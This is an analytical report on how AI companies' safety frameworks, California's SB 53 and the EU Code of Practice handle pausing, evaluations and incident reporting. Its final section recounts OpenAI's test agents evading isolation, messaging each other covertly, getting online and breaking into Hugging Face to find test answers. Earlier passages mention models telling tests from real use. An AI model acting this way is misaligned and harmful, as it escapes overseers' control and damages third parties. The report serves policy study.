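In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the company's general promise to delay. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
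- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until it at least matches their precautions.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither would apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it no longer promises to.

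Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that tests had often failed to settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that the federal government had shown little interest in AI safety, and that a company acting alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported.

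OpenAI's first framework, a test version published in 2023, included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk. OpenAI acknowledged in it that the categories it already tracked were almost certainly incomplete. When Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's 2025 framework, they found no explicit process for discovering unknown risks, and they cite no explanation from OpenAI for the change. The 2025 framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The requirement that risks be measurable may help explain the change, because a company that wants to concentrate on risks it can test has less use for an open-ended search. However, a risk that nobody has thought of can't meet that requirement until someone looks for it.

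Google DeepMind changed a promise about safety cases between two versions of its framework, both from 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. In version 2.0, the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. The company also removed a numerical example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. A material change to the framework a company uses to comply with SB 53 could now be a violation if the company doesn't explain it.

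### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic can fairly argue that it was learning. The first version of its policy said that the policy would change, and nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would be useful three years later. The company also kept one of its more demanding promises. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards in place for models that might help with biological or chemical weapons, even though it was unsure whether they had crossed the threshold. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests.

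The 2026 rewrite also added duties, including publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the policy. The company also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal, an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months early.

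The case that Anthropic retreated from its commitments rests partly on timing. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that before training models that needed stricter safeguards, it would define the tests for the next, more dangerous level. It dropped a version of that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated those safeguards. In May 2025 it also narrowed the group of insiders against whom the safeguards had to protect model weights. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. For instance, it said that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. Either change might be sensible by itself, but some suspicion is reasonable when a company relaxes its rules shortly before they become burdensome.

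Observers disagree about the pause promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund weigh the value of honesty about what one company can do against the risk that other developers will weaken their own commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word.

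Both readings explain part of the rewrite. The ambiguity of tests is a real lesson about the technology, and it justifies replacing fixed lists of safeguards with broader arguments about safety. But it does not explain why the duty to delay should depend on competitors. Anthropic had concluded that others would probably not stop, a consideration its 2023 footnote had ruled out. It did not claim to have found that its future models would be less dangerous than it had feared. On that point, "retreat under competition" is the more accurate description, even if the retreat was reasonable.

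Google DeepMind's changes are harder to judge because the company explained little about them. Version 3.0 of its framework also lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. When several developers judge risk relative to one another's models, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to do the same.

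Anthropic has since paused anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). About three weeks earlier, the company had determined that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A company can evidently pause after withdrawing a general promise to do so. But the 2023 promise covered training as well as release, and outsiders could see in advance what would trigger a pause.

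Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. California may therefore be able to enforce that framework, while the conditions for delaying a model remain in a policy that Anthropic can rewrite.

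## What changes when a law makes a developer's own safety plan binding?

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked little beyond criticism. SB 53 lets California fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own framework. The state can also fine the developer for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance or the catastrophic risks of its models.

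A company could break either rule without breaking the other. It might skip a promised test and say nothing, or run every promised test and misreport the results. The good-faith defense covers only statements, so a company accused of skipping a test will probably argue that it never promised the test, and much of the case will then depend on how the wording of its plan is interpreted.

In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no ruling on either complaint appears to be public.

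### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High and activated "the associated safeguards".

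OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists those safeguards in a table, with one column for the danger and another for the response. For a model with High cyber ability, the response column calls for strong security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or trying to escape. The response column sets no further condition on the misalignment safeguards, but the danger column describes the danger from misalignment as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

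The Midas Project relied on the response column. In its view, a High rating required misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI came close to agreeing that they were missing. It acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of staff's use of Codex, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. Its defense therefore depended on whether the safeguards were required at all.

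OpenAI addressed that question in a note near the end of the system card, published the day it released the model. The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability was combined with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the Midas Project's interpretation wrong. In the reported reply, OpenAI did not dispute that SB 53 made the framework binding.

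Other parts of the framework give each side some support. A second table, on emerging risks, links a misalignment report to long-range autonomy combined with High ability in any category. That link would be partly redundant if High cyber ability were always enough to require a report. OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards also begins with the plausible ways a danger could arise in a particular deployment, which fits a reading based on purpose. But the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show a model is safe even if misaligned. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued the point in a safeguards report instead of treating it as a reason no report was needed.

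Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The plain text favors the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it requires applying a condition from one column of the table to the next.

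The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. This would have been easy under SB 53, which only required OpenAI to publish the new text with a justification. OpenAI had nothing to amend if its note in the system card only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the note materially changed that meaning, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework, and the note did not meet that requirement.

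### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

Even under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were required if the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for such autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

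The system card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular gave it a set of multi-stage scenarios with realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. The framework also sets a high bar for long-range autonomy, since the model must be able to carry out a severe attack without direction, deceiving people where necessary. These results don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could do that, but they leave the question more open than the spokesperson suggested.

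OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of evidence as grounds to proceed. Only the second decision spared OpenAI a duty that its monitoring could not yet meet.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has described a similar problem. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. That policy was voluntary, and the threat of a fine is unlikely to reduce the pressure. Making a plan binding can therefore affect what a company concludes about its models as well as what it writes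 in the plan.

### A framework written for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's designated framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the company keeps for the EU's Code of Practice. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Frontier Governance Framework |
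|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, but none for manipulation |
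| Consequence of reaching a level | Listed safeguards at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Who oversees it | Safety Advisory Group | Legal department oversees updates, working with other staff |

The new document covers more kinds of risk but commits OpenAI to less on each. It no longer ties misalignment safeguards to a level of cyber ability, as the duty at issue in February did. If OpenAI released another model like GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could not base the same complaint on the new framework.

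Its September complaint concerned the tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier in any category. It instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

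OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. OpenAI had used the same phrase when it announced the newer framework in May, so its position predates the dispute. But the reply doesn't settle the legal question, because OpenAI had chosen the newer framework as the one that SB 53 makes binding.

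OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not link the tiers to particular measures. Forlini describes a stricter commitment to assign every model a tier in all four categories and to take particular measures at each tier. OpenAI did write that models undergo tests before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier, that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk, and that it documents the results in a transparency report. The summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires with each release must cover the assessments made under the developer's framework, but the act does not explicitly require the summary to name a tier.

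The complaint is therefore stronger for some categories than for others. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. A reader could work out that Astra's "critical" rating corresponds to Tier 3, so the omission keeps little information from the public. Harmful manipulation has no tiers and is not a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

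Loss of control is the most serious omission. AI self-improvement is the only main category in the Preparedness Framework that covers it, so the public could not learn from the framework's ratings whether a model can, for example, reliably evade monitoring. If OpenAI assessed this and published no summary anywhere, it may have broken the transparency rule. If it never made the assessment, it may have broken its own framework. Readers cannot tell which happened from a missing section in a system card, particularly because the act also lets a company publish the summary elsewhere.

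### Anthropic also keeps two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. But it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the act, rather than using that policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that this made Anthropic the first major developer to publish a compliance plan.

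Anthropic's compliance framework also covers more risks than its voluntary policy. As Anthropic describes them, the voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Gallagher still calls the framework "significantly thinner" because its risk tiers trigger no binding mitigations.

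Companies have ordinary reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the plan the law makes binding. Regulators define risks differently from companies, and Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A company may also want to try an ambitious promise without being fined if it proves unworkable. The voluntary policy is not always stricter in practice. Mowshowitz sees little in the current version of Anthropic's policy that is likely to bind the company.

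These reasons explain the missing safeguards less well than they explain the additional risk categories. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that uses the same four risk categories as OpenAI's and describes the mitigations required at each tier. A developer could therefore have satisfied regulators and still said what it would do when a model reached a tier.

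Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensured companies could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped the general promise in its voluntary policy to delay dangerous models.

### Symbolic compliance or poor drafting?

Careless drafting, followed by a convenient interpretation, is a plausible explanation for the February dispute and fits the facts better than a plan to evade the law. OpenAI wrote the disputed table in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it was not trying to get around an existing law. The framework's looseness was also public knowledge. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analyzed which actions it required, encouraged or merely allowed, and reached the conclusion in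 their title. A company set on avoiding liability would surely have amended the table before releasing the model, since doing so would have taken almost no effort.

That excuse is weaker for the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53 and published three months after the Codex dispute. OpenAI could have included the condition about autonomy that it said it had always intended, but it left out the whole duty. It then made three releases without publishing a tier. The first omission, in June, might have been an early mistake, but OpenAI had two more chances to notice it by September.

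The pattern resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with lawyers maintaining one document for the state while safety staff keep using another. Compliance would be symbolic if the legal document changed little about how OpenAI handles risk. The public evidence cannot establish that, and OpenAI may be managing the same dangers carefully under its own policy. The public ratings for cyberattacks and biological weapons suggest that it is at least assessing those risks. Loss of control is the harder case because the legal document adds most to the working policy there, and the Midas Project found no published assessment of that risk.

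Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity also requires a court or regulator to accept the company's interpretation. OpenAI has offered its interpretation, but no court or regulator is known to have accepted it. Official silence could have a similar effect if other developers concluded that they could reinterpret a framework in a system card on the day of a release without legal risk.

### The incentive to promise less

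Under SB 53, a company faces little legal risk from taking a precaution it hasn't promised. Once it writes that precaution into its framework, it can be fined for failing to take it, and the act offers no reward for promising more. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to keep running a test but leave it out of the framework, or to describe it too loosely for anyone to prove a breach.

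An example from before the law shows why precise commitments are risky for developers. In August 2025, as Gallagher recounts, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could compare the score with the limit, which would have been impossible if xAI had only promised "appropriate" mitigations.

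The fine is probably too small to have much influence on companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A finding that a company broke a safety law could do more damage, because customers, employees and legislators would notice. They might also object to a very thin plan, which gives a developer some reason to promise more than the minimum.

SB 53 limits the incentive in several ways, none of them very strong. A developer has to address all ten topics in the act, so it can't leave out thresholds or safeguards. But the act sets no minimum standard for them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could in effect announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That may be slightly overstated, because AGORA's copy of the act defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic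 risks", and an attorney general could argue that a plan to do nothing does not qualify. A weak plan would be much harder to challenge.

Companies must publish and justify changes to their plans, which makes it harder to weaken a plan unnoticed, but the act does not require the justification to be good. The act also gives a company up to 30 days after making a change to publish it, and the company could release a model in the meantime.

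The ban on misleading statements is a firmer limit because it applies however little the company has promised. Even a developer with a vague framework may not mislead the public about a danger it has found. But as ARI points out, the act does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. Any such duty would have to come from the company's own framework, so the incentive to promise less matters most here.

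European law could instead push developers to make more specific commitments, because its duty to mitigate systemic risks does not depend on what a provider has promised. OpenAI uses the same public document for Europe and California. If the AI Office persuaded OpenAI to attach specific safeguards to the tiers in that document, California could enforce them too.

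## What happens to evaluation requirements when they are put into practice?

Whether a model has reached a tier or threshold depends on how its developer tests it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Before they can do so, someone has to choose which risks to evaluate, which version of the model to test, which tests to use and what score counts as dangerous. Changing any of these choices can change the conclusion.

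### Which choices the Code of Practice settles

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the working groups that drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter is far more specific about testing than SB 53, which mostly requires companies to describe their own approach. But many of its provisions set a quality standard and let the provider decide how to meet it.

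| Choice | What the Code settles | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks | Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation | Whether other risks are systemic, and which scenarios to consider |
| Which version of the model | The versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and those with few safeguards | Which snapshots to test, and whether a model is similar enough to an older one to skip some of the work |
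| How much effort to draw out its abilities | At least as much as a relevant wrongdoer could manage, with the tools the model is likely to have in use | Who that wrongdoer is |
| Which test | Rigorous, state-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing | The method and the proxy tasks |
| What score counts | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, plus a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
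| Who decides | The provider, which must document who is responsible | Which people, and how they reach a decision |
| When | A full assessment before the model goes on the market | When to run lighter tests during development |

The list of four compulsory risks is the firmest part of the Code. A provider must define risk tiers for each of the four and may use other criteria only for risks outside the list. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four. If OpenAI is following the Code, the fuller version it keeps for the AI Office should include them.

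Which version is tested matters because a model can keep changing until its release, and often afterwards. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the date on the system card. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. The result would not reflect any ability the model gained after that snapshot.

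A provider can also do without outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the older model without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

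Elicitation is developers' term for drawing out a model's full ability. It can include giving the model better tools, more attempts or more computing power, or training it further on the task. For example, a model that solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. A developer that reports single attempts would therefore publish a very different score for the same model than one that reports the best of five.

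The Code requires providers to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. But the provider also writes the scenario that determines who those people are, and a lone amateur would justify much less effort than a well-funded laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with this part of the Code. One entry records flexible limits on computing in cyber tests and best-of-five results in some weapons tests. Noam Brown, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, wants safety frameworks to account explicitly for the computing power a model uses during a test when determining whether it has crossed a threshold.

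The numbers in the Code's evaluation rules mostly concern procedure. The drafters considered at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, and providers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The drafters did not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and a provider may give its estimate of a risk in words, such as "moderate".

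The provider decides whether to release a model, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Signatories to the Code must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organization, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They must also explain to the AI Office how they reached the release decision, but the Code does not require the office's approval.

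### Who fills the gap when standards are late

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues defined "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. According to a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. A small group of companies can therefore set the baseline from which the AI Office judges each of them. Edelman used decades of court decisions to show how employers' own practices became the legal standard, and the drafters wrote a version of that process into the Code itself.

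Technical standards from an independent body could supply a different baseline. The AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on the Code until such standards exist. European standards bodies have already missed an August 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk systems, such as those that employers or police forces use. The Commission has proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that in the meantime providers tend to write down what they consider adequate, and that their documents come to define how the law is understood in practice and will probably be cited in the first court cases. The same outcome is at least as likely for frontier models, because few outsiders have the expertise or access to write a competing standard.

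Other organizations supply some of the missing guidance. METR (2025) published a sample framework with wording that companies can copy, and an older version followed a draft of the Code. The Code's drafters urged the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes. The office can also shape practice through its compliance dialogues, though a provider may treat that advice as less binding than a published standard.

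An official standard can also become outdated. In 1978, US agencies issued guidelines on how to tell whether a hiring test was discriminatory. The agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. They do not quite fit AI tools, so employers now have to work out how to apply them. A standard for testing frontier models could become outdated much faster.

Just Security proposes judging a rule by whether a regulator can compare a provider's conduct with something the provider did not choose itself. The Code partly meets this test. The AI Office can ask a provider to justify its methods, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to request and evaluate a model. But if officials think a provider has set a tier too high, they have to argue from words such as "appropriate".

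### Judgment after an inconclusive test

In two recent system cards, Anthropic had to decide whether a model could help develop new biological or chemical weapons when the tests gave no clear answer. One is the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

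Anthropic reworded its threshold definitions in its August risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definition for new biological weapons now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. He considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. The new wording helped determine which results would matter in the next tests.

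In November Anthropic faced the CB-2 question again with Mythos 5.2. Participants used the model on research problems about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, presumably as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, so a better setup might have produced stronger reports.

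Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher score would have changed the decision. Without such a number, staff could judge each model only slightly better than the last and never act. A fixed number would prevent that drift but might be wrong from the start, since nobody knows how feasible a model's bacteriophage plan must be before that model could help with a weapon.

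Developers also differ in what they do when a test cannot exclude a danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. For GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, OpenAI instead took the lack of evidence from proxy tests as grounds to proceed. The Code's safety margin favors the cautious approach because it requires providers to allow for tests that understate a model's ability. A provider could still argue that its margin was wide enough.

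### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's decision about AI-accelerated research left even more to judgment. Zinner explains that the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but has not yet observed it.

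In May 2026, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. However, it found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, and based its own agreement partly on information that emerged after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal survey about staff's use of the model among the supporting material that Anthropic shared privately.

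In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any measure of AI progress, so the calculation could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

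METR also interviewed employees and analyzed internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

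On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share offering, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz still objected to the system card's conclusion, noting that METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

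Counting expectations about future models can help a company act sooner. Benchmarks measure models whose research is already finished, so a company that waits for them will tend to act late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. Its redactions also kept METR from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. The public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic acted early in November or should have acted in July.

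Anthropic disclosed its decision in a prospectus, where it can be liable to investors for leaving out an important risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have contributed more than any AI law to making the decision public.

### What fuel and air-quality tests missed

Regulators in other fields have found that test results can drift away from results in ordinary use. Until 2017, carmakers in Europe measured a new model's fuel consumption in a laboratory, on a 20-minute cycle with gentle acceleration. In the 2018 update of its series *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. It found that real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% for cars new in 2001 and by 39%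 for those new in 2017. The group attributed much of the growth in this gap to carmakers' increasing use of tolerances in the test procedure. Changes in driving habits are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The EU began phasing in a new test in September 2017. It lasts 30 minutes, reaches higher speeds and gives carmakers less freedom over things like the test car's weight. Using German drivers' fuel records, the same research group later estimated the gap under the new test at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. The Commission's data from fuel meters inside cars registered in 2021 showed gaps of about 24% for petrol cars and 18% for diesels. These estimates come from different drivers and methods, but they suggest that the reform removed a good part of the gap and that some of it soon returned.

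Many particle pollution monitors in the United States sampled the air only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the same areas on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weekly traffic patterns cannot explain the difference, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week. The difference came mainly from periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

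Model testing resembles fuel testing in that the company prepares the product, knows the procedure and can benefit from each tolerance. The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption widened for years under the same official test, and an AI developer could likewise choose slightly more favorable test conditions with each release. As with air monitoring, a developer knows when its full assessment is due and could take more care then than it does later. Models may also behave differently when tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguishing tests from real use has become more common.

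Neither study is evidence that AI developers game their tests, and AI developers' incentives differ somewhat from carmakers'. Carmakers always gained from a lower fuel consumption figure, while AI developers want low scores for danger but high scores for skill. In cybersecurity, the same ability can raise both scores.

The larger difference is that outsiders can measure less about AI models than about cars. Carmakers all ran the same test, and drivers could compare the result with the fuel they bought. AI providers choose their own tests, and nobody can observe the true probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so no one could calculate a figure like 39% for a frontier model. The nearest equivalent to Zou's satellites is evidence from models already in use. Under the Code, providers must monitor their models after release and give outside evaluators access to them, which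 could show that a test missed something. But providers collect much of this evidence themselves, and for the most serious risks it may come only after the harm has begun.

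## Why can serious incidents go unreported under reporting duties?

A model can pass its tests and still do something dangerous later. California, New York and Illinois rely on incident reports to learn when that happens, but the developer usually sees the evidence first and decides whether the event fits the legal definition of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

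### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was running to test how well several of its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The company had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had tried to cut the models off from the internet. But the agents, separate copies of the models working on different tasks, found ways to exchange messages and get online. Some attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a shared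 message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and getting online without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
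| 8 July | OpenAI finishes its repairs, and agents get back online the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
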